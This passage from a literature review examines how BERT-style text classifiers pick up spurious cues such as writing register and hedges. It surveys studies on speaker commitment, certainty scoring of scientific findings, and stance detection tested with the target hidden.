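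The place cue barely affected A2R, which scored 50.5% on the normal Yelp test and 50.1% on the reversed one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it learned to discard the added sentence. Discarding sentences doesn't remove the register cue, which runs through all of them, and with that cue A2R's score on Yelp fell more than BERT's. This may be partly because A2R is small, with only 2 million parameters.

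CR was least affected by register, but it scored 7 points lower than BERT on the normal Yelp test and 15 points lower on the normal Go Emotions test. Its 64.1% on the reversed Go Emotions test also overstates how well it did. Its F1 averaged equally over the four emotions was only 39.7, which suggests that it did much better on common labels than on rare ones.

AFR made almost no difference in these four tests. One possible reason is that it can only give more weight to examples already in the training data, which at λ = 1 contains no formal one-star reviews or casual five-star reviews. This can't be the whole explanation. In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) reused the author-style reviews but kept only those with two or four stars, ratings at which both styles occur. BERT scored 92.0% overall and 85.0% on the worst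 of the four combinations of rating and style. AFR raised the worst score only to 85.4%.

Zhou and Zhu's method, CCR, raised it to 88.7%. CCR trains the entries of a text's vector to vary independently, then retrains the last layer to give more weight to the entries that matter most to the correct label. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise. BERT's 7-point gap between its overall and worst scores is modest. Two-star and four-star reviews are easy to tell apart by their content, so style has less to add.

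### Why a model prefers one feature to another

In the Yelp experiments, BERT predicted the right number of stars for only about 60% of reviews without a strong cue, so register gave it information that it could not get from the content alone. To see which of two features a model prefers, researchers need training data in which both predict the label equally well.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 tasks of this kind. Each pairs one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains "the", while every sentence labelled 0 has neither. A model could learn either rule and make no errors in training. Each test sentence has only one of the two features. Warstadt and colleagues score the model by the correlation between its answers and the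 grammatical rule, which is 1 if the model always follows that rule and −1 if it always follows the surface feature.

The experiment covered 12 RoBERTa models pretrained from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on an estimated 30 billion words. Most models could learn either feature, surface or grammatical, when it alone predicted the label. When both predicted the label, the 12 models trained on less text mostly relied on the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base favoured the grammatical feature with any consistency, and it still relied on the surface feature much of the time.

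The models also favored some surface features over others, with little preference for sentence length but a strong one for title case, where each word starts with a capital letter. Even when the word "the" predicted the label perfectly, RoBERTa-base usually relied on grammar instead. This is weak evidence that classifiers may not rely on hedges either, since hedges are also individual words.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule when such sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. In one task that set irregular past-tense verbs against title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 such sentences in 10,000.

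More pretraining therefore reduced models' reliance on surface features but did not eliminate it. The original BERT's pretraining falls between the last two steps of this scale. ModernBERT was pretrained on dozens of times more text than RoBERTa-base, so it might need fewer exceptions before it stops relying on a misleading cue. However, recognizing an "-ing" verb is much easier than working out what a text claims. Warstadt and colleagues point out that RoBERTa-base still uses surface shortcuts in natural language inference, which also requires knowledge of meaning and of the world.

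How easily a model can detect each feature also affects its choice. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, call this extractability and measure it by minimum description length (MDL). MDL is the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the model's representations of the texts. If a classifier learns the feature quickly and accurately, few bits are needed. For a cue *s* and the feature *t* that really determines the label, they compute

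relative extractability = MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*)

A high ratio means that the real feature is easy to detect compared with the cue.

Their first test used a small neural network and sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of a 2. In one version, the label depended on whether the sequence contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect as the cue (a ratio of about 1.3). The network learned this rule without errors when only 0.1% of the training sequences had the cue without the real feature. In another version, the label depended on whether the first number equalled the last, which is much harder to detect (a ratio of about 0.001). The network kept making errors even when such counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

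Lovering and colleagues repeated the test with BERT, RoBERTa and other pretrained models on 20 pairs of features in generated English sentences. The task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, because its negation is in the wrong place for "ever". A model that only checks for a negation word will accept both.

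For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect. This share had a correlation with relative extractability of −0.82 for BERT and −0.74 for RoBERTa, so models needed fewer counterexamples when the real feature was easier to detect relative to the cue. When the real feature was easier to detect than the cue, models used it without any counterexamples. The researchers caution that they did not establish cause and effect, since they compared different features instead of making the same feature easier or harder to detect.

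Training speed fits this account. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) studied cues already present in about 239,000 pairs of Chinese questions, labelled by whether the two questions matched. They picked out words for which at least 80% of the examples containing them had the same label. BERT, RoBERTa and the Chinese encoder ERNIE all reduced their training error faster on pairs with these words, though those pairs may also have been easier for other reasons.

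If extractability works the same way in stance detection, a classifier could learn to rely on hedges, because "may" is easy to spot, while deciding which side a writer takes can require the whole text and some knowledge of the target. The classifier might then need many examples that break the usual link between hedging and stance before it stops using the hedge.

### Planted cues and ordinary data

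A planted cue shows what BERT can learn, which may differ from what it learns from ordinary data. Zhou and colleagues planted very strong cues. Their insertion probabilities imply that register accounts for half of the variation in Yelp stars at λ = 1 and about a fifth at λ = 0.6. Hedging was a far weaker cue in IBM's argument ratings, and a cue that weak would probably have little effect on BERT. But some naturally occurring cues are as strong as the planted ones, such as the word "may", which Mistral 7B used almost exclusively in neutral hypotheses.

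In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for the cues that BERT and RoBERTa use after ordinary training. A language model proposed patterns and wrote a short program to check for each one in a text. The researchers kept ten patterns that were linked to a label in MultiNLI, including negation in the hypothesis and heavy word overlap between the two sentences. GPT-4o then edited each pattern out of a sample of examples without changing the correct answer. If the classifier gave the linked label a lower probability after the edit, it had been using the pattern.

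BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of its linked label by ten. So a strong correlation in the training data does not guarantee that a classifier will use it. However, a single edit can remove several patterns, so the measured effects may overstate what each one contributes.

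On two sets of film reviews, BERT used none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test. This result offers limited reassurance because the patterns were mostly sentiment words, and GPT-4o had to preserve the sentiment when it removed them, so the edited review presumably expressed the same feeling in other words. The method also cannot detect reliance on style, because nobody can write a short program that reliably recognizes formal prose, so it does not show whether BERT learns to use register from ordinary reviews.

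As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated Zhou and colleagues' experiment on ModernBERT, Ettin or DeBERTaV3. Ravuru and Srivastava's study is recent, but it also used BERT and RoBERTa.

A more basic gap is that Zhou and colleagues planted no hedges and did not test stance. The closest they came to a hedge was "honestly" and its synonyms, which are also short comments by speakers on their own statements. BERT's response to these words suggests that it could learn to treat "it seems" as a sign of opposition if the training data linked the two. But "may" weakens a claim in a way that "honestly" does not, so an experimenter who planted "may" in reviews or political posts would first have to decide whether the original labels still applied.

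## Tests of how far a speaker is committed to a claim

In tests of speaker commitment, the label records how firmly the author presents something as true, so a hedge should change the label, which makes these tests the most direct evidence on hedging. A classifier can fail them by ignoring a hedge, or by giving it its usual effect when the rest of the text cancels it.

### A scale from −3 to 3

Speaker commitment, which researchers also call event factuality or veridicality, is not the same as truth. For example, a politician who flatly states a falsehood is fully committed to it. Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025), in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, warn against confusing commitment with truth.

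On the usual scale, 3 means that the author presents an event as real, −3 means that the author presents it as not having happened, and 0 means that the author doesn't commit either way. In a news sentence about helicopters flying over New York to locate stranded people, "flying" is rated 3 and "locate" is rated 0, since a search can fail. In a sentence saying that some plates "may have come" from a machine shop, "come" is rated 1.4.

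Besides hedges, the verb that introduces a claim also influences these ratings. Linguists summarise a verb's effect as a signature with two signs, one for plain sentences and one for negated ones. A plus means the embedded claim holds, a minus means it doesn't, and a zero means it may or may not hold.

| Verb | Signature | Plain sentence | Negated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| manage to | +/− | "They managed to raise the tax" (they raised it) | "They didn't manage to raise the tax" (they didn't) |
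| forget to | −/+ | "They forgot to raise the tax" (they didn't) | "They didn't forget to raise the tax" (they raised it) |
| realize that | +/+ | "They realized that the tax had failed" (it had) | "They didn't realize that the tax had failed" (it had) |
| believe that | 0/0 | "They believed that the tax had failed" (open) | "They didn't believe that the tax had failed" (open) |

A verb's signature can change with the construction. "Forget that" has the signature +/+, unlike "forget to". Questions and conditionals also affect commitment. For example, "Did they realize that the tax had failed?" no longer commits the speaker to the failure.

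A modal verb such as "may" weakens a claim when it applies to the event, but it can have little effect when it applies to the verb that introduces the claim. In one novel, a character "could hardly believe that she had a daughter" old enough for university. "Could" is a modal and "believe" normally leaves a claim open, yet raters gave the claim a score of 2.38, because people say they "could hardly believe" facts that surprise them.

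Not all datasets let raters reason this way. The annotators of FactBank, a collection of news text, had linguistic training and instructions to set aside their knowledge of the world. They rated anything introduced by "said" as open, since people can say false things. Untrained raters often treat the same reports as fact. Goldin and colleagues went further towards fixed rules and gave their annotators a list of words for each level of confidence. A classifier trained on such labels would be right to look for those words. (Goldin and colleagues tested models only on a different label, whether a claim is worth fact-checking.)

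### BERT on seven datasets

The most detailed test of an encoder on this task is in Jiang and de Marneffe's *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021). They fine-tuned the larger BERT on seven English datasets. For each event, they combined the final vectors of the words describing it into one vector, which a small added network turned into a single number. They trained the model to reduce the gap between that number and the human rating. They trained some models on one dataset and others on all seven, and averaged three runs of each. The table gives the best correlation between predictions and ratings on new sentences.

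| Dataset | Kind of text | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FactBank | news | 0.91 |
| CommitmentBank | news, fiction and conversation | 0.89 |
| MegaVeridicality | artificial sentences with almost no content | 0.88 |
| RP (named after Ross and Pavlick) | short sentences from ten genres | 0.87 |
| UW | news | 0.87 |
| UDS-IH2 | blogs, emails and other web text | 0.86 |
| MEANTIME | news | 0.57 |

Most of these scores are high. MEANTIME is an exception partly because its ratings cluster near 3, which leaves little variation to predict. But the test was fairly easy for BERT, because Jiang and de Marneffe removed CommitmentBank and RP sentences on which raters disagreed sharply, and split RP and MegaVeridicality so that the same verbs appeared in training and testing.

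They then trained BERT on the three news datasets and the web text, and tested it on CommitmentBank and MegaVeridicality. In both test sets, every rated claim sits inside another clause, as in "Someone was misinformed that something happened". On CommitmentBank, BERT's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.50 for a set of handwritten rules and 0.33 for an older neural network. On MegaVeridicality, BERT reached 0.60, below the older network's 0.64.

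Unfamiliar constructions may not explain the whole drop, because the datasets also follow different rating conventions. When Jiang and de Marneffe pooled all seven datasets, the correlation on FactBank fell from 0.91 to 0.84, even though the training data included FactBank sentences.

Replacing BERT with RoBERTa made little difference. The two models' predictions correlated at 0.95, so they must have made largely the same mistakes. RoBERTa's pretraining used roughly ten times as much text as BERT's. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, more pretraining made models less reliant on surface features, but here it barely helped.

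### Expected inference

BERT could reach these correlations by learning the typical rating for each combination of verb and construction. Jiang and de Marneffe call this rating the expected inference. For an RP sentence with "convinced" and no negation, it is the average rating of the training sentences with the same verb and construction and no negation. For CommitmentBank, they averaged over sentences with the same verb and environment (negation, modal, question or conditional). For the three news datasets, they used the output of the handwritten rules. They left out UDS-IH2, for which no such output existed.

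If BERT relies on these patterns, its errors should grow when a sentence departs from its pattern. Jiang and de Marneffe tested this with a regression:

|prediction − rating| ≈ *a* + *b* × |expected inference − rating|

A model that repeated the expected inference would have *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A model whose accuracy did not depend on the pattern would have *b* = 0. The estimates of *b* were 0.47 for RP, 0.27 for CommitmentBank, 0.26 for UW, 0.18 for MEANTIME, 0.14 for MegaVeridicality and 0.07 for FactBank. In RP, *a* was 0.29, so BERT's expected error was 0.29 on a sentence that fitted the pattern and 1.69 on one whose rating was 3 points from the expected value.

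FactBank's low figure reflects its strict rating rules. In 44% of BERT's errors on FactBank, the annotators had not judged whether a reported event happened, but BERT treated it as a fact. BERT apparently learned to do this from the datasets with untrained raters.

Mistaken human ratings can also produce positive slopes, because both sides of the regression use the same rating and a mistake in it increases both errors at once. RP is especially vulnerable to this because each sentence had only three raters. Another finding is that ratings for RP sentences with the same verb, construction and polarity had an average variance of 0.64, while BERT's predictions for them had only 0.19. Some of the extra variation in the ratings is presumably noise. Individual sentences are more persuasive evidence, because a reader can judge whether the rating makes sense.

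### Sentences that break the pattern

"I don't think the tax works" normally means the speaker thinks it doesn't work. This pattern makes up 58% of the negated items in CommitmentBank, and BERT got most of them right. But one speaker in the dataset, talking about married couples, said "I don't think it's been until recently" that people accepted two people as a family. Here the negation applies to "until recently", and the speaker means that people did come to accept this, but only recently. Raters scored the speaker's commitment to the embedded clause at 1.25, and BERT predicted −1.99.

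BERT made the same mistake when the negated verb was in a different part of the sentence. One writer did not believe it was boastful to say that very few of certain items "ever needed amendment". The writer is clearly claiming that few needed amendment, and the rating was 2.3, but BERT predicted −1.94, as if "I do not believe" applied to the claim about amendments.

The pattern fails in an RP sentence without any negation. The sentence begins "I was convinced that they would fetch up at the house in Soho" and continues "but it appears I was mistaken". People who write "I was convinced" usually leave some chance that they were right, and most such sentences in RP have ratings between 0 and 1.5. Here the second half contains a hedge, "it appears", but mainly withdraws the claim, and the sentence was rated −2. BERT predicted 0.98, close to its average of 1.05 for un-negated sentences with "convinced",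 so the second half seems to have made almost no difference to its prediction.

To find out what BERT was missing, two trained linguists classified the worst 10% of its errors on CommitmentBank and RP by what had led raters to their answers.

| What explains the human rating | CommitmentBank (55 errors) | RP (250 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding context | 61.8% | 11.6% |
| The verb's standard meaning | 21.8% | 35.2% |
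| How likely the event was in the first place | 9.1% | 12.8% |
| Other factors, such as tense or the subject's authority | 3.6% | 27.2% |
| Probable annotation mistake | 3.6% | 13.2% |

Context dominates in CommitmentBank because its items include the preceding sentences, whereas RP's items are single sentences. The second row complicates the idea that BERT depends too much on verbs, because in these cases the verb's textbook meaning would have given the right answer. "Did not see that" normally implies that the embedded claim is true, but its ratings in the training data ranged from −2 to 2, and BERT predicted a value near the middle. It had learned the average of its examples, which sometimes differs from the verb's meaning.

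The table also lacks a comparison group. It covers only BERT's errors, and context may have been just as important in many sentences that BERT got right. Jiang and de Marneffe acknowledge that BERT doesn't always get a sentence with one of these features wrong.

BERT failed on some of MegaVeridicality's artificial sentences even though they have no context for it to miss. Raters gave "Someone misled a particular person to do a particular thing" a score of 2.7, because the sentence implies that the person did the thing, but BERT predicted −1.6. It had seen "misled" in training, but mostly in constructions such as "was misled that", where the embedded claim is false. Jiang and de Marneffe expect that adding more examples of each verb in each construction would fix this, but no short list of examples could fix the errors that come from missing context.

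### Certainty in scientific findings

Researchers often measure certainty by counting hedges. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, tested this method on findings from news stories and the abstracts of scientific papers. Trained annotators rated how certain each finding sounded on a six-point scale, producing ratings for 1,551 findings. Findings with more hedges tended to be rated less certain, but the correlation was only 0.55 in magnitude.

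One reason is that writers can express doubt without a hedge. "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains none of the listed words. Another is that hedges differ in what they apply to. Doubt about whether something is true sharply lowered overall certainty, while doubt about an exact figure, as in "approximately 250 individuals", hardly lowered it. Word lists also miss many hedges. *FACTWASH* (2026), which describes a tool for catching rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, tested a hedge list against expert annotations in documents not used to build the list. Of the words the list flagged, 89% were hedges, but it found only 66% of the hedges the experts had marked.

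Pei and Jurgens then trained four models to predict the ratings. Two were simple regressions, one using the frequency of each hedge and the other using all the words but not their order (a "bag of words"). The other two were fine-tuned encoders, RoBERTa and SciBERT (a version of BERT pretrained on scientific papers). The table gives each model's correlation with the ratings, first on the full test set and then on a random sample of findings, in which hedges are rarer.

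| Model | Full test set | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted hedge counts | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| All words, order ignored | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| SciBERT | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The hedge model's score is surprisingly low, given that a plain count of hedges had a correlation of 0.55 in the annotated data. Pei and Jurgens attribute the low score to the small share of findings that contain hedges. The model also had to learn a separate weight for each hedge from little more than a thousand findings, many of which had no hedges. It may therefore have learned bad weights, so its low score is only weak evidence that hedges are uninformative.

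SciBERT's ratings depend on more than a list of hedges. On the random sample, they account for about 32% of the variation in certainty, compared with 19% for the bag of words. The difference could come from word order, but it could also come from pretraining, which gives words with similar meanings similar vectors. An encoder fine-tuned on examples with "suggests" may therefore handle "hints" correctly even if that word never appeared in the fine-tuning data. These correlations also do not show that SciBERT separates how a finding is worded from what it is about, because topic words will help predict certainty if findings on some topics usually sound tentative.

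Pei and Jurgens's SciBERT also performed well on new data. In *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, Shao and Sourati (2025) labelled 949 sentences from life-science papers and compared five ways of scoring them. SciBERT did best, slightly ahead of an older neural network and well ahead of a count based on 540 hedges. It also beat GPT-4, queried in September 2023. However, only 50 of the sentences were labelled "certain", so the test mostly measured whether a method could tell uncertain sentences from neutral ones.

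A scorer that does well on such a test can still miss a change in hedging within a sentence. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make each of 400 scientific findings sound more certain or less certain by changing as few words as possible. The edits typically changed two to four words, for example by replacing "is" with "may be" or adding "clearly". Two BERT-type scorers, including Pei and Jurgens's, could not reliably detect these changes. They gave almost all the sentences high certainty scores, which left little room to distinguish moderately certain sentences from very certain ones.

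Some failures went in the wrong direction. When a language model changed a finding that one thing "may be more important" than another to say it "can matter more", the SciBERT scorer rated the new version as much less certain. Belem and colleagues chose this example for its extreme disagreement with their own method, so it isn't typical.

Their own method uses GPT-5.4 mini to judge which of two texts sounds more certain. Its judgements matched the average human judgement better than the stronger BERT-type scorer's ratings did. But GPT-5.4 mini compared the two texts side by side, while the scorers rated each text alone, so the result doesn't show whether the model or the method made the difference. An encoder trained on pairs might do considerably better.

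These results matter for studies that use certainty scores. Pei and Jurgens applied SciBERT to 6,586 findings that appeared in both an abstract and a news story, and it scored the news versions as less certain. This contradicts earlier research on science journalism, which found that journalists tend to remove hedges. But the two versions also differ in register, and SciBERT would produce the same result if it scored everyday prose as less certain than scientific prose. The regression controlled for length and readability, which cover only part of the difference in register.

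### Guilt in crime stories

Hedges can change what readers think an author believes without changing what the readers themselves believe. In *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives*, Kreiss, Wang and Potts (2020) collected ratings of both beliefs for 1,821 short articles from local US news sites. Readers used a slider from 0 to 1 to rate how likely it was that the suspect was guilty and how strongly the author believed the suspect was guilty. After each answer, they highlighted the words that had influenced them. Most articles had at least five raters for each question.

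Readers highlighted words such as "allegedly" more often when explaining their answer about the author than their answer about the suspect. This fits an earlier experiment by Kreiss and other colleagues, in which hedges affected readers' views of the author's belief but not their own views of the suspect's guilt. An encoder trained on these data should therefore use "allegedly" to predict answers about the author's belief but give it little weight when predicting answers about guilt, even though the stories are the same.

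BERT had trouble with both questions. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Model | Reader's own view | Author's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average rating | 0.0119 | 0.0121 |
| BERT, using its whole-text vector *C* | 0.0121 | 0.0137 |
| BERT, averaging the vectors of all tokens | 0.0106 | 0.0113 |
| The same, with both kinds of extra training | 0.0095 | 0.0107 |

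Standard BERT did no better than always predicting the average. The best version was first pretrained further on about 470,000 unlabelled crime stories, then trained to predict both the ratings and the words readers would highlight. Its error was 20% below the baseline for readers' own views and 12% below it for the author's belief, the question on which hedges should help most.

Kreiss and colleagues then used integrated gradients to examine which words influenced the predictions of a version of BERT that had not been trained on the highlights. The method gradually changes an uninformative input into the real text and adds up how much each word's change moves the prediction. Each word's total, called its attribution, is positive if the word raises the predicted guilt rating and negative if it lowers it.

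Words that readers highlighted unusually often tended to have higher attributions, but the correlation between the size of a word's attribution and the share of its uses that readers highlighted was only 0.07. Kreiss and colleagues suggest that this weak relationship is why training on the highlights helped, though they allow that integrated gradients may be too rough an approximation.

The most highlighted words, which include forms of "allege" along with "accused" and "charged", had mainly positive attributions. If the pattern holds for "allege", the model was treating a word that signals the author's caution as evidence of guilt. That would be a reasonable guess in crime reporting, where "allegedly" usually comes with an arrest, but the hedge weakens the author's commitment to the claim of guilt. Kreiss and colleagues did not report whether attributions for hedges differed between the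 two questions, a comparison that would have tested this directly.

The selection of stories also made hedges hard to learn from. To enter the collection, a story had to contain at least four of five word stems, including "alleg" and "suspect". Nearly every story therefore had such words, so their presence did little to distinguish one story from another.

### Larger datasets and newer models

More training data has not solved the problem. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) labels 112,276 events, far more than any earlier dataset, as certain, possible, possibly not, certainly not or unknown. About 94% are certain. The best encoder, a BERT variant, had an F1 of 96.3 on certain events, but always answering "certain" would do about as well on that label. It found only 37.5% of the possible events, which typically contain words such as "may". Because the data contain so few hedged events,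 labelling unclear events "certain" adds little to the training loss.

Li and colleagues also had models identify the words that supported each label. In 31% of the errors that an encoder based on RoBERTa made on this second task, it had labeled the event correctly but selected the wrong words. These errors don't necessarily mean that the model reached the right label for the wrong reasons, because it selected the words in a separate step, and that selection need not reflect what had determined the label.

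Fine-tuned encoders remain competitive with prompted language models when the claim is false. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested how well models classify Reddit replies to misinformation as belief, correction or other. DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with 67 million parameters, had a higher overall F1 than any of the language models that were only prompted. Belief was still the hardest label, with an F1 of 0.52, and its results varied much more across parts of the data than those for corrections.

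In the newest work on FactBank, *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) used a fine-tuned DeBERTa only to find the events in a sentence, and a prompted language model to judge commitment to them. DeBERTa found events with an F1 of 89.0, compared with 83.3 for the best language model they tried. With OpenAI's o1 as the language model, the combined system reached 78.9 on the author's commitment, slightly above the previous record of 76.6.

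Systems of this kind did far worse on the commitments of people whom the author quotes. The best, which used DeepSeek's R1, scored 25.3, and the one with o1 scored 19.2. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the company is committed to the phase-out, but the author is committed only to the claim that the company said so. Most of the R1 system's errors on these commitments came from naming the wrong source or misidentifying the events, and only 53 of the 326 errors that Murzaku and Rambow counted were wrong judgements of commitment. A stance classifier applied to news faces the same difficulty, because a quoted opponent's firm claim that "the tax has failed" may be no evidence of the journalist's own position.

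No published study seems to have tested ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3 on Jiang and de Marneffe's sentences. Their result for RoBERTa makes it doubtful that pretraining alone would improve performance much, though ModernBERT was pretrained on far more text than RoBERTa.

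## Stance classifiers tested without the target

Another way to test what a stance classifier relies on is to hide the target, which it should need. "The policy is harsh but necessary", from the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), supports the policy but opposes a campaign to repeal it. A classifier that does equally well with the target hidden must be getting its answers from the text alone, much as hypothesis-only classifiers do in natural language inference.

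That doesn't mean it relies on phrasing. Someone who reads "The tax works" without knowing the target can guess that it is the tax. In the dataset built for *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), about 81% of the targets appear explicitly in the text. And if a dataset pairs each text *x* with only one target *t*, an ideal classifier loses nothing when the target is missing:

*p*(label | *x*, *t*) = *p*(label | *x*)

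A dataset can also contain topics on which most posts take the same stance. If nine in ten posts about a tax oppose it, a classifier can score well by recognising the topic and predicting "against". A hidden-target test therefore shows whether a classifier needs the target to score well on a dataset, but further tests are needed to establish what it used instead.

### Tweets about company mergers

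The best-known hidden-target test is in *tWT–WT* (Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly, 2021). It used WT–WT, a collection of 51,284 tweet–target pairs about five mergers, four in healthcare and one in entertainment. *Will-They-Won't-They* (2020), which introduced the collection, presented it as a strong challenge to existing systems. A tweet is labelled "support" if it indicates that the merger will happen, "refute" if it indicates that it won't, and otherwise "comment" or "unrelated". One tweet reports that analysts consider the Aetna–Humana deal "still Probable" and the Anthem–Cigna deal "Unlikely". It supports the first merger and refutes the second, so even a hedged forecast counts as taking a side.

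Kaushal and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model pretrained on tweets, once with the target and once without. When trained on three healthcare mergers and tested on the fourth, both versions had an average F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.74 for human experts and 0.23 for random guessing. The target helped when the topic changed. When trained on all four healthcare mergers and tested on the entertainment merger, the version with the target scored 0.43 and the version without it scored 0.35.

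The dataset helps explain the near-human performance without the target. Its 51,284 pairs contain 50,210 different tweets, so a classifier that gave each tweet a single label could still get 98% of the pairs right. Many of the cue words are also part of the claim. "Block" appears in 22% of the refuting tweets, and a tweet that says a judge will block a merger indicates that the merger will fail. A classifier that relies on this word could misread "nobody will block the merger", but it would still be responding to part of the claim rather than to tone or caution.

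Classifiers may also use sentiment as a shortcut. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), supporting tweets averaged 0.24 and refuting tweets 0.66. Kaushal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that sentiment and stance are linked, but the direction is surprising, because news that a deal is going ahead would seem more positive than news that it has collapsed. Either the paper swaps the two averages or its sentiment model, trained on film reviews, scores business news incorrectly.

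They repeated the comparison on five other Twitter datasets. The table gives F1 averaged equally over the labels.

| Dataset | With target | Without target | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 (five topics) | 0.695 | 0.675 | 0.243 |
| Multi-target (pairs of politicians) | 0.657 | 0.654 | 0.197 |
| RumourEval 2017 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.213 |
| RumourEval 2019 | 0.604 | 0.577 | 0.223 |
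| Encryption debate | 0.755 | 0.778 | 0.464 |

The encryption result says little, because that dataset has only one target and hiding it removes no information.

Kaushal and colleagues then rebuilt WT–WT so that classifiers would need the target. They added a negated version of each merger as a new target, with the "support" and "refute" labels swapped, and paired tweets with mergers that the tweets didn't discuss, labelled "unrelated". After retraining on this version, BERT without the target scored 0.26, barely above random guessing. A low score was inevitable because the same tweet now appeared with different labels. BERT with the target scored only 0.51, so it used the target poorly even when its training data required it to.

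### Topic and sentiment in SemEval-2016

SemEval-2016 is the best dataset for working out what a classifier uses when the target is hidden, because its annotators also recorded each tweet's sentiment and whether its opinion was about the target. *Stanceformer* (Garg and Caragea, 2024) tested classifiers with the target hidden on four of the dataset's five topics: atheism, feminism, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. Hiding the target lowered BERT's F1 by 1.19 points, from 61.31 to 60.12. It lowered the F1 of BERTweet, an encoder pretrained on tweets, by 1.60 points, from 64.23 to 62.63.

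One explanation is that the models identify the topic and predict its usual stance. Yuan, Zhao and Qin found in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (2022) that always choosing each target's most common stance scored 67% on SemEval-2016, close to the 69.2 of their BERT classifier. In the training data, 59% of the tweets about atheism are against it, while 4% of those about climate change reject the target, "Climate Change is a Real Concern".

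But this high score depends on pooling the topics. The usual measure on SemEval-2016 averages the F1 for "favour" and the F1 for "against". Within one topic, a majority vote never gives one of these labels, so its F1 for that label is zero and its average cannot exceed 50. Pooling removes this limit, because the majority vote is "favour" on climate change and "against" on the other topics. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) reports 65.2 for the majority vote with the topics pooled, but 40.1 when each topic is scored separately and the scores are averaged.

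Garg and Caragea averaged their scores over four topics. On those topics, the majority vote averages 39.6 in Mohammad and colleagues' results, about 20 points below BERT with the target hidden. So BERT was using something in the tweets besides the topic.

Mohammad and colleagues measured how well sentiment alone could predict stance. They converted human sentiment labels, which came from annotators who never saw the target, into stances. For each topic, they used whichever conversion scored better, either positive to "favour" and negative to "against" or the reverse. The reverse can be right for a topic such as atheism, where a positive tweet may be religious. The resulting score is an upper limit for any method that uses only sentiment, since a real sentiment classifier makes mistakes and isn't told which conversion is best.

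The table compares this limit with the majority vote and with a simple classifier whose features are short sequences of words and characters and whether the tweet names the target. Scores are averages over the five topics.

| Method | All tweets | Opinion about the target | Opinion about something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common stance for the topic | 40.1 | 44.1 | 28.6 |
| Perfect sentiment labels | 53.1 | 61.0 | 30.0 |
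| Simple classifier | 58.3 | 62.5 | 37.9 |

Perfect sentiment labels are fairly useful for predicting stance when a tweet expresses an opinion about the target, but almost useless when the opinion is about something else, which is the case for a third of the dataset. For example, "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" is positive about Bush, but a reader infers that its author opposes Donald Trump. When the topics were pooled, perfect sentiment labels scored 57.2, lower than the majority vote.

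On Garg and Caragea's four topics, predicting stance from perfect sentiment labels would score 57.8 on average, slightly below BERT's 60.1 with the target hidden. Much of BERT's score, but not all of it, may therefore come from sentiment. On abortion, perfect sentiment labels would score only 41.3, while BERT with the target scored 61.1. The hidden-target test cannot show whether the rest comes from slogans, names such as "Benghazi", or the claims themselves.

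### Replies to rumours

On social media, the target is often another post. Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, used RumourEval 2019 to study replies to tweets that had started rumours. Each reply supports the rumour, denies it, queries it or merely comments.

Li and Scarton first checked how often people need the original tweet to judge a reply's stance. Two annotators guessed each reply's stance without seeing the original and said whether they needed it. If the guess was wrong, the researchers counted the original as necessary. By this standard, the original was unnecessary for 72% of the denials in the test set, 30% of the queries, 13% of the supporting replies and none of the comments. Denials are easy to judge without the original because they often contain negation or an explicit rejection, such as "This is false". The annotators agreed on only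 72.5% of replies, so these percentages are rough.

Li and Scarton then fine-tuned BERTweet with and without the original tweet. They scored both versions with a weighted F2, which counts missed examples of a label more heavily than false alarms and gives more weight to support and denial than to the other labels.

| Input to BERTweet | All replies | People need the original | People don't need it |
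|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 0.477 | 0.346 | 0.749 |
| Reply and original tweet | 0.435 | 0.329 | 0.635 |

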